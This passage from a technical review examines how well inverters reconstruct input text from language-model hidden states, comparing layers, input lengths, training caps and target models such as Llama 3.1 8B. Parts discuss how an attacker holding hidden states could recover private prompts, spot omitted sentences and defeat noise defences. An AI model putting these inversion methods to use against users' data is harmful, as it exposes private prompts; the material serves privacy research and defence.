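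A proper bound needs held-out texts, but this estimate uses training losses, which can be lower than losses on new texts. Rep2Text also trains with label smoothing, and a smoothed loss isn't a cross-entropy. The published losses are more likely to be unsmoothed, though. With this vocabulary and amount of smoothing, the loss can't fall below about 1.15, so a smoothed loss of 1.33 would mean almost perfect prediction, which fits poorly with a token F1 of 0.48.

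If every text has its own state, as the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies, then the state determines the text. H(X | h) would be zero, and the state would contain all of the roughly 71 bits. The 31 bits that Rep2Text still lacked would then measure the inverter's limits. Differences between layers or target models likewise mostly show how easily an inverter can extract the text, since in principle all of it is there.

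### What success doesn't show

A reconstruction that clearly beats a suitable floor shows that the state contains information about the text, but not that the target model uses this information. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a detail from an early layer can remain in the state even if no later layer uses it. An inverter might recover the word "nine" from the museum sentence even if the model's next prediction would be the same with "ten". To test whether the model uses a detail, a researcher would have to change that part of the state and see whether the model's output changes.

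Some researchers try to learn what a model knows by training a second model, a direct reader, to answer questions from the first one's hidden states. Li and colleagues tested whether direct readers obtain anything beyond the input text, using questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. One direct reader, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), received the states of all positions in Llama 3.1 8B. An inverter reconstructed the text from the same states, and an ordinary copy of Llama answered from the reconstruction alone. The reconstructions matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question and did worse on athletes' sports and positions. When only one state was available, reconstructions by T5-base matched or beat another direct reader, Patchscopes, on three of the six, even though Patchscopes was counted as correct if any of its 32 attempts contained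 the answer. When Patchscopes had only one attempt, the reconstructions did better on five of the six. The input text is often enough to answer these questions, so success on them is poor evidence that a reader has found the target model's own knowledge.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues showed that direct readers can also add information from their own training. They invented people with made-up home countries, foods and sports, and trained the readers' underlying model, but not the target model, on these facts. Given the target model's states, LIT named the right favourite food 45% of the time. There were at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains some of this, but the target model couldn't have supplied the facts. LIT probably identified the person's name from the states and filled in the rest from its own training. An inverter's decoder could do the same with a real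 person, for example by adding a correct birth year learned in pretraining.

### What failure doesn't show

A failed reconstruction shows that one inverter, with its particular design and training, did not extract the text. For example, an inverter scored 0.96 on the patient's sex before preference training, but no better than the floor on the same states afterward. The states contained the information, but someone who tested only the later version might have concluded that it was missing.

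Readers could also mistake a low score caused by a small training set for a property of the hidden state. Rep2Text's scores rose with more training passages, even though the target model stayed the same.

The reason an inverter fails matters most for privacy. If a company adds noise to its hidden states and an existing inverter then fails, the noise may have destroyed the information, or it may only have made the states unfamiliar to that inverter. Retraining the inverter on noisy states would help distinguish the two. If the retrained inverter recovers the text, the information survived. If it also fails, there is stronger evidence that the noise protects the text, especially if the same inverter works well on states without noise and other designs fail too. A better inverter might still succeed.

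## Experiments that vary the layer

Depth affects full-sequence and single-state inversion differently. Before the first layer, each position's vector is its token's embedding row. Full-sequence inversion can therefore recover the whole text by looking up every vector, and its accuracy can only fall as layers add to those vectors. Single-state inversion uses only the last position's vector, which at first identifies only the last token. Its accuracy has to improve initially, because attention needs at least one layer to bring information about earlier words to the last position. It may fall again in higher layers, depending on what they add.

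In a layer sweep, researchers store hidden states from several layers for the same texts, train a separate inverter on each layer's states, and compare the inverters' scores.

### Rep2Text does best near the middle

Zhao and colleagues tested Rep2Text at six of the 32 layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate adapter for each layer on 16-token Wikipedia passages and kept the decoder, a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B, frozen.

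| Layer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

ROUGE-1 is close to its maximum at layer 5. The last token's embedding row identifies only one of the 16 tokens, so attention must bring most of the recoverable information to the last position within the first five layers.

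Wording and structure scores peak around layers 10 to 15 and then decline. Between layers 10 and 30, ROUGE-L falls from 0.47 to 0.37 and the structure rating from 0.66 to 0.53. The topic rating barely changes, staying at 0.91 up to layer 20 and slipping to 0.88 at layer 30. The inverter gets the subject right about as often from a deep state as from a middle one, but it reproduces less of the original sentence.

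The exact layer of each peak is less certain. Scores varied between passages with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so an average over 1,000 test passages has a sampling error of about 0.007. The drop in the structure score from layer 10 to layer 15 is much larger than this error, but layer 15 scores only 0.01 higher than layer 10 on entities. That small gap is weak support for Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that details about entities may require deeper processing. The best layer also depends on the target model, ranging from the middle of Mistral 7B to near the top of Gemma 7B.

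### A later sweep does best near the top

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues tested layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the study's six text sources and its question scores.

Recovery generally improved with depth. Layer 3 was much harder to invert than the middle and upper layers. The researchers used validation texts to choose a layer for each decoder, and they chose layer 31, the final layer in their numbering, for all three decoders in the sweep (Llama 3.1 8B itself, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B). The pattern held for Mistral Small 24B, where they chose layers 34 and 39 out of 40. One round of preference training raised the scores at most layers but did not change the overall trend.

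Deeper layers helped more for some sources of text than for others. Scores for news and scientific text improved most clearly from early to late layers, especially on questions about details. Scores for reviews and tweets that express a feeling were good by the middle layers and then levelled off. Chat messages gained less from the deepest layers. On Wikipedia, gist scores were low at every layer, and detail scores improved little in the later layers.

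Zhao and colleagues suggest that an inverter can recover the general feeling of a text from early layers, while specific facts are easier to recover from deeper ones. This explanation fits the results for reviews and news articles, but Wikipedia text is at least as factual as news and gained little from deeper layers.

The curve also depends on the system that decodes the states. The researchers also trained Activation Oracles, language models that answer questions directly from a state inserted into their own layers. An Activation Oracle for Llama did best at layer 27 and got worse at layer 31, where the inverters did best. For Mistral Small 24B, the best layer was 19 for the Activation Oracle and 39 for the inverter that used Mistral as its own decoder. The oracles and inverters shared the same training texts and target models, so a peak at some layer can't be a property of the hidden states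 alone.

### Why the two sweeps disagree

The two sweeps studied versions of the same model and reached nearly opposite conclusions. They differ in many other ways.

| | Rep2Text | AVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | base | instruction-tuned |
| Layers | 5 to 30 | 3 to 31 |
| Length of texts | 16 tokens | up to 64 tokens |
| Sources | Wikipedia | six, including Wikipedia |
| Training texts | 640,000 | 165,760 |
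| Adapter | two-layer network with a skip path | cross-attention |
| Decoder | frozen | tuned |
| Score | word overlap, embeddings, ratings | answers to questions |
| Best layers | 10 to 15 | 31 |

The choice of texts probably explains part of the disagreement. Rep2Text used only Wikipedia, and late layers helped least on Wikipedia in the later study. If that study had also used only Wikipedia, it would have found a much weaker trend.

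The difference in scores may explain another part. Rep2Text's decline is steepest in wording and structure, which the question scores don't measure directly. A reconstruction can lose the original phrasing and still support the right answers. But the difference in scores can't explain everything, because Rep2Text's topic rating measures something close to gist and doesn't rise with depth either, though it had little room to rise because it was already 0.88 at layer 5.

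Instruction tuning could also matter, though the results give some reason to doubt it. A model that has learned to answer requests may need a good summary of the whole message by its last token, and may build it in the upper layers. If so, chat messages should gain most from depth, but they gained less than news and scientific text.

The passages also end differently. Rep2Text cuts its passages after 16 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence or even a word, as in "The list of ship". When the cut falls inside a word, the upper layers have to predict the rest of it. The Wikipedia texts in the later study end with a complete sentence. After a full stop, the next word depends more on the subject of the text, so the upper layers may keep more information about the subject, though neither study tests this.

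The adapters process deep states differently. Rep2Text's adapter adds the original state to the output of its two-layer network, and hidden states usually have larger values in higher layers. A deep state could therefore dominate the sum unless training increases the gates to compensate. The cross-attention adapter has no skip path and normalises the vectors it makes from the state. A tuned decoder can also learn to interpret unfamiliar soft tokens, which may help more with deep states than with middle ones.

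One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would train both inverters on the same texts, using the same six layers of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, and score every reconstruction with both sets of measures. If the best layer changed with the inverter, the cause would be the adapter or the tuned decoder. If it changed with the version of Llama, the cause would be instruction tuning. If the same reconstructions scored highest at different layers on ROUGE and on question scores, the cause would be the measures.

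That design needs 24 training runs. Rep2Text took about 14 GPU-hours per adapter, and supervised training of the other inverter took about 12, so the total would be roughly 310 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,900 for the whole of the later study. Repeating the runs with texts of a different length would double the GPU-hours and show whether length matters. If the inverter were the cause, a few more runs with the cross-attention adapter and a frozen decoder would show which of its parts was responsible.

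### From recording a token to predicting the next

A hidden state stores information that attention at later positions can use and provides the basis for predicting the next token, and the balance between these two functions changes with depth. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) measured this change with linear probes on a 12-layer language model with 92 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. One set of probes predicted the token just before each state's position, and another predicted the token just after it.

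In the museum sentence, "opens" comes after "Oslo" and before "at". The vector at "opens" starts as the embedding row for that token, and attention in the lower layers adds information about "Oslo". If "Oslo" appears again later in the text, an attention head at that position can give a high weight to the position of "opens", because it followed the same word. The model can then raise the probability that "opens" comes next.

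To check whether the model relies on this information, Kim disabled the three attention heads that attended most strongly to the preceding token. For tokens that completed a word pair from earlier in the text, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.30. Disabling heads that paid little attention to the preceding token raised it by only 0.02.

The information about the previous token then became much harder to extract in the last two layers. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, which means it typically gave the correct previous token a probability of about 12% at layer 10 and 2% at layer 12. Layer 12 still held some of this information, since guessing the previous token from the current one alone gives a loss of 5.24. The top layer was much better for predicting the next token, with a probe loss of 3.69, compared with 5.24 for a guess from the current token alone.

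This change happens near the top because of the model's structure. Attention in each layer uses the states from the layer below, so no attention head uses the top-layer states. Only the output head uses them, to predict the next token. At the top layer, a record of "Oslo" in the state at "opens" is therefore useful only if it helps to predict "at".

This leaves two possible reasons for the loss. The record could fade because the model no longer uses it, or the information needed for prediction could displace it. Kim compared the ordinary model with designs that separate keeping the record from making predictions, and the results suggest that the record is displaced.

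One of these designs has two stacks of 12 layers with separate weights. The first stack builds states for attention to use, and the second predicts the next token. In the first stack, the loss for the previous token was still only 2.03 at the top layer. In the second, it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

Another design gives every token two positions, one for storage and one for prediction. The model doesn't use the top-layer states at the storage positions, so they could lose information about the input without affecting its predictions. The probe's loss there was still only 2.70, compared with 4.29 at the prediction positions. The information apparently persists even when unused, as long as the same vector isn't also used to predict the next token.

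These results fit Rep2Text's finding that wording becomes harder to recover in upper layers, but they can't explain the whole decline. Rep2Text's scores already fall between layers 15 and 20 of 32, whereas the change in Kim's model comes in the last two layers. Rep2Text's sweep also stops at layer 30. The results fit the later sweep less well, because that sweep found the best recovery at the final layer. The gist of a text may survive the change because it helps predict what comes next, while the exact previous word often doesn't. Kim's model is also very small compared with Llama 3.1 8B, and its probes tested for only one neighbouring token.

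Prediction is only part of the reason a token becomes harder to identify with depth. In Kim's experiments, probes for the current token got worse in higher layers even in untrained networks with random weights. Each layer adds to the vector, so the token's original embedding becomes a smaller part of the total whether or not the additions help with prediction.

### Tokens that disappear inside names

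In an earlier study, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a much faster loss in certain places. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each probe used the state at one position to predict the token there, one of the three tokens before it, or the one after it.

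The researchers then tested the probes on sentences about well-known subjects, including 5,063 that Llama 2 7B completed correctly. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply at the last token of a subject's name, but not at other tokens in the same sentences. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon failed to identify "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars", but their accuracy did not drop this way at "Star".

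Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They also found it at the last tokens of names in Wikipedia articles and of words split into several tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a useful meaning alone. The researchers propose that the early layers combine such pieces into a representation of the whole word or name, and that doing so overwrites the separate tokens.

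They measured the size of the effect as the fall in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layers 1 and 9:

drop = P₁(correct token) − P₉(correct token)

If the probe for "Star" gives it a probability of 0.9 at layer 1 and 0.1 at layer 9, the drop is 0.8. Feucht and colleagues used these drops to build a score that is high when the probabilities for a group of tokens drop together and those for the surrounding tokens don't. They then used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into groups of tokens. Names or split words made up 45% of the groups that occurred repeatedly in Llama 2 7B, but only 5% in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large, so it splits fewer words, and many of its groups were longer phrases or pieces of code. The method also missed nearly all the names and split words in both models. Although the drop is clear on average, it is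 therefore a poor way to identify individual names.

"Erasure" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports. A linear probe can fail because the information is gone or because it has changed into a form that a single matrix can't extract. If the state at "Wars" represents the film as a whole, a probe for the token "Star" may fail even though a language model could write out "Star Wars" from the same state.

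Rep2Text gives some reason to prefer this second explanation. It recovered the most text from layers 10 to 15, just after the layers in which Feucht and colleagues measured the drop. But its passages are general Wikipedia text, and many don't end with a name, so this evidence is indirect. A more direct test would use passages that all end with a name and compare how well a probe and an inverter recover that name at each layer.

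### The states of all positions

In their most complete sweep across layers for full-sequence inversion, Wan and colleagues tested the embedding lookup and the target model's output head, applied directly to each state. Neither method requires training. The table shows their F1 scores, out of 100, on Llama 2 7B.

| Layer | Embedding lookup | Output head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 73 | 2 |
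| 10 | 65 | 2 |
| 15 | 62 | 3 |
| 20 | 54 | 13 |
| 25 | 39 | 18 |
| 30 | 26 | 20 |
| last | 17 | 23 |

The embedding lookup gets steadily worse with depth, while the output head gets better and overtakes it at the last layer. The output head predicts the next token, and F1 ignores word order, so if the head predicts "opens" at "Oslo", "opens" counts as a recovered word because it occurs in the sentence. The right-hand column is therefore probably a rough measure of how well the model predicts its own input, and its rise doesn't mean that the tokens become easier to recover near the top. Read this way, the two columns show the same change that Kim found with probes, from states that resemble their own token in low layers to states that resemble the next token in high layers.

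The change is much more gradual here than in Kim's model. The embedding lookup loses 20 points by layer 10, long before the output head starts to improve. Much of that early loss may be unrelated to prediction, because the lookup compares deep states with raw embedding rows and cannot adjust for what the layers have added. On ChatGLM-6B, which was trained partly to fill in blanks, the embedding lookup stayed above 90 up to layer 15 and then fell to 61 at layer 20.

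A trained inverter can make that adjustment. At layer 30 of Llama 2 7B, Wan and colleagues' Embed Parrot reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.66, about the same as the embedding lookup's 0.65 at layer 0. This suggests that the lookup's decline at deeper layers is mostly due to the lookup method itself.

Wan and colleagues chose layer 30 because it was difficult for the other methods. They expected Embed Parrot to do even better on shallower layers but left that test to future work. Because they trained on only one layer per model, their results can't show how steeply a trained full-sequence inverter's performance declines with depth. Later designs scored high at middle layers, which suggests that the decline could be small over the first half of a model. For example, Li and colleagues' tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B reached a BLEU above 95 with states from layer 15.

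### Searching through more layers

Search-based inversion provides another comparison, because it uses the target model itself and doesn't depend on training data. Dong and colleagues designed two searches, Embedding Recovery for shallow layers and Token Basis Selection for deep ones. They ran both on 479 short instructions, using the hidden states of all positions in Llama 2 7B.

| Layer | Search | Token F1 | Exact match |
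|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 88 | 6% |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56 | 4% |

Depth makes these searches harder partly because of how they adjust their guesses. A search calculates how a small change to each input vector would affect the mismatch between the guess's states and the observed ones. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product with one factor per layer:

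∂(mismatch)/∂h(0) = ∂(mismatch)/∂h(l) · J(l) · … · J(1)

Here J(l) describes how the output of layer l responds to changes in its input. If each layer multiplied the gradient by ten, eight layers would multiply it by 100 million. For Embedding Recovery, Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around 10¹² at layer 8. Steps based on such large gradients are unstable. The method's token F1 at layer 16 was only 8 on a sample of 200 texts.

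Token Basis Selection limits the problem by using a fixed set of directions and keeping values within a narrow range. Its gradients at deep layers stayed about as small as at shallow ones, and it still recovered much of the text at layer 24.

Its token F1 is six points lower at layer 16 than at layer 24, which a simple loss of information with depth can't explain. The averages have standard errors of about 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The reconstructions from layer 16 contained more stray words from other languages, such as Russian and Korean. Dong and colleagues found that the search stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 and about 30,000 at layer 24. They suspect the optimisation is the cause, although a lower learning rate didn't help. Layer 16 still gave slightly more exact matches, but its failures were worse.

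Even at the top layer, the search reproduced 19 of the 479 instructions exactly and reached a token F1 of 56. Wan and colleagues' embedding lookup scored 17 at the last layer of the same model, though on different texts. The top-layer states therefore still contain much recoverable information about the input tokens, even though they are no longer close to the tokens' embedding rows.

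## Experiments that vary the length of the input

Longer inputs make the two kinds of inversion harder for different reasons. In full-sequence inversion, each extra token adds another hidden state. Słowikowski and Majewski note that these states determine the text at any length, so the difficulty is in computing the text from them. In single-state inversion, the inverter gets one vector however long the text is. With Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 512 numbers per token for an 8-token passage but only 64 per token for a 64-token passage.

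### One state for a longer passage

Zhao and colleagues trained separate Rep2Text adapters for Wikipedia passages of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target model and decoder. They tested 128 and 256 tokens with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B in both roles. They also repeated the 16-token test with this model to link the two series.

| Measure | 8 tokens (8B) | 16 tokens (8B) | 32 tokens (8B) | 64 tokens (8B) | 16 tokens (3B) | 128 tokens (3B) | 256 tokens (3B) |
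|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Structure | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Entities | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Topic | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

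Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery is reliable for passages under 16 tokens, but the scores show no threshold at that length. ROUGE-1 drops most between 8 and 16 tokens, by 0.14, then by 0.08 from 16 to 32 tokens and 0.04 from 32 to 64. Even at 8 tokens, fewer than half of the word pairs match.

A typical 8-token original is "who enforce New Zealand's regulatory building control". The inverter returned "the enforcement of New Zealand statutory building control", which scores 0.63 on ROUGE-1, close to the average for that length. The inverter changed the grammar and replaced "regulatory" with the near-synonym "statutory", but its output keeps almost all of the original's information.

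One of the published 64-token passages scores 0.41, slightly above average for its length. The original says that the office of Advocate General for Northern Ireland became separate in April 2010, when policing and justice powers passed to the Northern Ireland Assembly. It ends by saying that "the position is not supported by a distinct government department". The reconstruction describes an unnamed Scottish office that dates from 1999, and says that "the office is not a ministerial post". The inverter recovered the kind of office and the theme of devolution, but got the country, the date and nearly every specific claim wrong.

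The two texts have 55 and 53 words and share 22, if "members" counts as a match for "member". Of those 22, 18 are common words such as "the", "of" and "is". The other four are "created", "office", "government" and "member".

Overlap of this kind inflates ROUGE-1 on long texts. Six words ("the", "of", "and", "to", "a" and "in") make up about a fifth of ordinary English prose, so two unrelated passages of 200 words could easily score near 0.2. This may be why ROUGE-1 stays at 0.30 between 128 and 256 tokens. ROUGE-2, which is harder to raise by chance, has fallen to 0.07 by then.

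The topic rating holds up much better, at 0.68 even for 256 tokens. The entity rating drops from 0.69 to 0.39 in the tests longer than 64 tokens, about as steeply as the structure rating, so Zhao and colleagues' description of it as fairly stable is reasonable only for the shorter inputs. An inverter can therefore still identify the subject of a long passage from a single state, but it often gets the people and places wrong.

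Some long passages are exceptions. The inverter reconstructed a 64-token passage about the film *Rush Hour 2* with a ROUGE-1 of 0.84, including the names of the director and the writer. It also added that the first *Rush Hour* film came out in 1998, which is true but was not in the passage. Once the inverter had the title, it could probably fill in much of the rest from facts its decoder had learned in pretraining.

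Another passage came from the technical description of a German submarine, a paragraph that many Wikipedia articles repeat almost word for word. The inverter reproduced the right template but started too early, with the submarine's displacement, and stopped before the electric motors at the end of the original passage. This error is more likely in long passages cut from the middle of an article.

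### Why one state gives less of a long passage

Zhao and colleagues describe the last token's state as an information bottleneck that tightens as the text grows. The vector has room for far more than 64 tokens, so its size alone can't explain the limit. More likely, because the state serves to predict the next token, the target model keeps less of the earlier tokens' exact wording in it, or keeps that wording in a form that is harder to decode.

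The last token explains a small part of the decline. The state began as that token's embedding, and the token is 1 of 8 in the shortest passages but 1 of 64 in the longer ones. If the inverter always gets this token right and each word is one token, its success rate on the remaining tokens must still fall from 57% to 35% to produce the published scores.

Differences between the adapters may explain more of the decline. The largest matrix in the Rep2Text adapter grows with the length of the passage, from about 67 million weights at 8 tokens to 537 million at 64. Every adapter trained on the same number of passages, but larger adapters may need more of them. The 64-token adapter also trained with a learning rate three times as high as the others. Repeating the longest tests with several times as many training passages would show how much of the decline comes from training.

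But the general pattern doesn't depend on Rep2Text's design. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports a sharp decline with length for Mamba, a non-transformer language model that stores everything it has processed in a fixed-size state. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar loss when a system compresses whole documents into 64 vectors. The reconstructed text keeps the topic but changes many words and names.

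### All states, longer prompts

For full-sequence inversion, Dong and colleagues trained their T5-base inverter on states from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using short instructions from the Instruction-2M collection. They tested it on three collections whose texts differ in average length. F1, BLEU and embedding similarity are out of 100.

| Test texts | Average tokens | Token F1 | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Exact match |
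|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M | 26 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 61% |
| NoRobots | 89 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 83.9 | 13% |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 72.9 | 47.0 | 93.6 | 0% |

Dong and colleagues take these results as evidence that the inverter scales poorly to longer prompts. But the source of the text changes with the length, and only the shortest texts come from the collection used in training. If length were the main cause, the inverter should do worst on the 177-token texts, but it scores higher on them than on the 89-token texts, both in token F1 and, by almost ten points, in embedding similarity. SyntheticGPT consists of machine-written instructions for chatbots, which may be more predictable than the NoRobots texts.

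Exact match falls steadily as the input gets longer, but it would do so even if the inverter's accuracy per token were the same at every length. The 13% exact match on NoRobots probably comes mostly from its shorter texts.

A second inverter of the same design gives stronger evidence that the training texts matter more than input length. Dong and colleagues trained it on 9,485 NoRobots texts of up to 3,384 tokens. It reached a token F1 of 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens, while the Instruction-2M inverter reached 65.8 on texts less than a tenth as long.

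Researchers could isolate the effect of length by cutting the same long texts to 25, 100, 400 and 1,000 tokens, as Zhao and colleagues did with Wikipedia at shorter lengths. This would take little compute because, with the causal mask, one run of the target model on the full text would supply the states for every shorter version.

### A cap on the length of training texts

Before training the NoRobots inverter, Dong and colleagues tested limits of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens per training text. A limit of 256 worked best, even for long prompts, and 1,024 made the reconstructions worse.

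The next table shows the three lower caps. Dong and colleagues trained these inverters on states from Llama 3.1 8B, tested them on states from Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, and report that the change of model made little difference. The test texts were the 100 longest in a collection of questions to mental health counsellors.

| Training cap | Token F1 | BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
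| 128 tokens | 54.1 | 10.4 | 86.7 |
| 256 tokens | 78.6 | 53.1 | 94.5 |
| 512 tokens | 63.3 | 32.7 | 90.0 |

A cap of 256 also did best on long coding prompts, although the scores there were much lower.

The inverter can produce outputs longer than its training texts, which were capped at 256 tokens. To reach a token F1 of 81.6, it must recover at least 69% of the original tokens, even if everything it writes is correct. For a 1,000-token input, that is about 690 tokens. T5 can go beyond its training length because it represents position by the distance between two tokens and treats all large distances alike. The inverter can therefore learn to translate states into words from short texts and do the same for longer ones.

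A cap of 128 may be too low for the inverter to learn to produce long outputs. A BLEU of 10 alongside a token F1 of 54 would be consistent with reconstructions that stop early, because BLEU penalises outputs that are too short.

It is harder to explain why higher caps hurt. NoRobots test texts average 89 tokens, so most training texts are probably shorter than 256 tokens, and raising the cap mainly lengthens a small number of texts. If the training loss averages over all tokens in a batch, each of these long texts then counts as much as ten or more ordinary ones, and the inverter learns from a less varied mixture.

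Short training may also have favoured the lower cap, since longer texts could be slower to learn from and still give a better inverter in the end. Dong and colleagues compared the caps after at most three passes over the data, and found that the inverter didn't generate prompts until the third. They extended training to ten passes only for the 256-token cap, where an inverter reached a token F1 of 88.8 on the counselling questions with Llama 3 8B, ten points above the score in the table. Some of that gain may come from training on a different model's states, but it suggests that the three-pass inverters would have improved considerably with more training.

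The best cap is therefore specific to this training set and schedule, and probably not a property of the hidden states. For a 70B target model, the best cap was also different, at 512.

### Whole sentences go missing

When the T5 inverter fails on a long prompt, it typically leaves out whole sentences, most often from the middle or the end. Dong and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for an attacker, because a missing sentence may contain the key information. The remaining text can still be fluent and accurate, so a reader may not be able to tell from the wording that anything is missing.

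Token F1 doesn't distinguish omissions from scattered errors. Suppose an inverter reconstructs a 200-token message correctly except that it drops one 40-token sentence. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. An inverter that gets every ninth token wrong has the same F1, but it might only misspell a diagnosis that the first inverter omits.

The decoder's design makes such gaps possible. For each word it writes, the decoder has to locate the corresponding encoder outputs, and T5's cross-attention has no built-in record of its position in the input, so the decoder must rely on the content. If two sentences begin alike, as when a person writes "I told him" several times in one message, the decoder could continue from the wrong one and skip everything in between. It could also generate its end marker too soon, because it was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. Either would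 explain the observed pattern, but Dong and colleagues don't test for the cause.

An attacker who has a hidden state for every token can detect a large omission, because the number of states equals the number of tokens in the original. A reconstruction with 160 tokens from 200 states, for example, is probably incomplete. An attacker who also has the target model can locate the gap by running the reconstruction through it. The new states will match the observed ones up to the first error and differ from there on.

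Splitting the hidden states into blocks and inverting each block separately might prevent omissions, since each output would be short. The inverter would have to train on states from late in long texts as well as from the beginning, because a state at position 900 contains information from many more tokens than one at position 9.

The hidden states still contain the sentences that trained inverters leave out. Dong and colleagues used a search and the target model's weights to recover a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token F1 of 86.9.

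### One state and all states from the same model

The studies above use different texts, scores and decoders, so their results don't directly show how much an inverter gains from the states of all positions. Li and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing both settings on the same short factual texts, using states from layer 15 of two target models. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100.

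| Target model | Last state, T5-base | Last state, copy of target | All states, copy of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.34 | 6.47 | 95.46 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.38 | 3.49 | 95.88 |

The two target models, Llama and Ministral, are equally easy to invert when the inverter receives all the hidden states. When it receives only one, Llama's scores are two to three times as high as Ministral's, but both are very low.

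The texts are only about ten words long, so single-state inversion becomes less accurate than full-sequence inversion well before length becomes a problem for the latter. One fragment reads "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." The full-sequence inverter reproduced it exactly. With only one state, T5-base changed the date to September 23, 2003, while the copy of Llama changed it to September 14, 2004 and rearranged the sentence. Another fragment describes someone as the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow. T5-base changed the names to Michael Swan and Joe Swan, and the copy of Llama wrote about a brother of George Boolas and William Boolas. The full-sequence inverter got both names right and only added the word "this" at the start.

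The single-state inverters did poorly despite receiving more training than the full-sequence ones. Li and colleagues trained each single-state inverter for an estimated 192 GPU-hours and each full-sequence inverter for 96, stopping the full-sequence runs early because those inverters learned so quickly. T5-base had not converged after two days, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

The training texts may have especially disadvantaged the single-state inverters. All the inverters were trained on web passages, usually several sentences long, but tested on fragments. The number of states gives the full-sequence inverter the length of the text, while the single-state inverters have to infer it. The copy of Llama sometimes turned a fragment into a complete sentence, as a model trained on full passages might. Rep2Text, which trained and tested on Wikipedia passages of equal length, recovered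 far more of its 8-token texts than these BLEU scores would suggest, though no one has run the two systems on the same fragments.

BLEU also exaggerates the difference in useful content. T5-base's version of the release date, for example, has seven of the nine original words. Li and colleagues' question-answering tests are a fairer measure. Averaged equally over the six kinds of question, an ordinary copy of Llama was right 64% of the time with the full-sequence reconstructions, the same as with the original text, and 31% of the time with T5-base's single-state reconstructions.

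## Comparisons between models of different size, family and tuning

Inverters recover more text from some target models than from others. This difference is hard to attribute to size or family, because two published models usually differ in several ways at once, including width, depth, vocabulary, training texts and later tuning. The choice of layer, or a setting in the inverter's training, can also change which model yields more text.

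### An 8B target and a 70B target

Dong and colleagues trained their T5-base inverter on states from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The 70B model has 80 layers and states of 8,192 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers for Llama 3 8B. The table gives token F1, out of 100, on long counselling questions and long coding prompts for different caps on training text length. The 8B scores are from the earlier comparison of caps, in which inverters trained on Llama 3.1 decoded states from Llama 3.

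| Training cap | Counselling, 8B | Counselling, 70B | Coding, 8B | Coding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 54.1 | – | 28.4 | – |
| 256 tokens | 78.6 | 55.6 | 40.6 | 28.5 |
| 512 tokens | 63.3 | 90.8 | 31.5 | 60.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | – | 88.7 | – | 55.6 |

The larger model looks much easier to invert with a cap of 512 tokens but much harder with a cap of 256, so neither row alone measures the effect of size.

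Comparing each model at its best cap is fairer, and gives the 70B model a 12-point lead on the counselling questions. Training for ten passes instead of three raised the 8B score to 88.8, two points below the best 70B score, so much of that lead may come from short training. The 70B model's score of 55.6 could also come from an inverter that had not finished learning.

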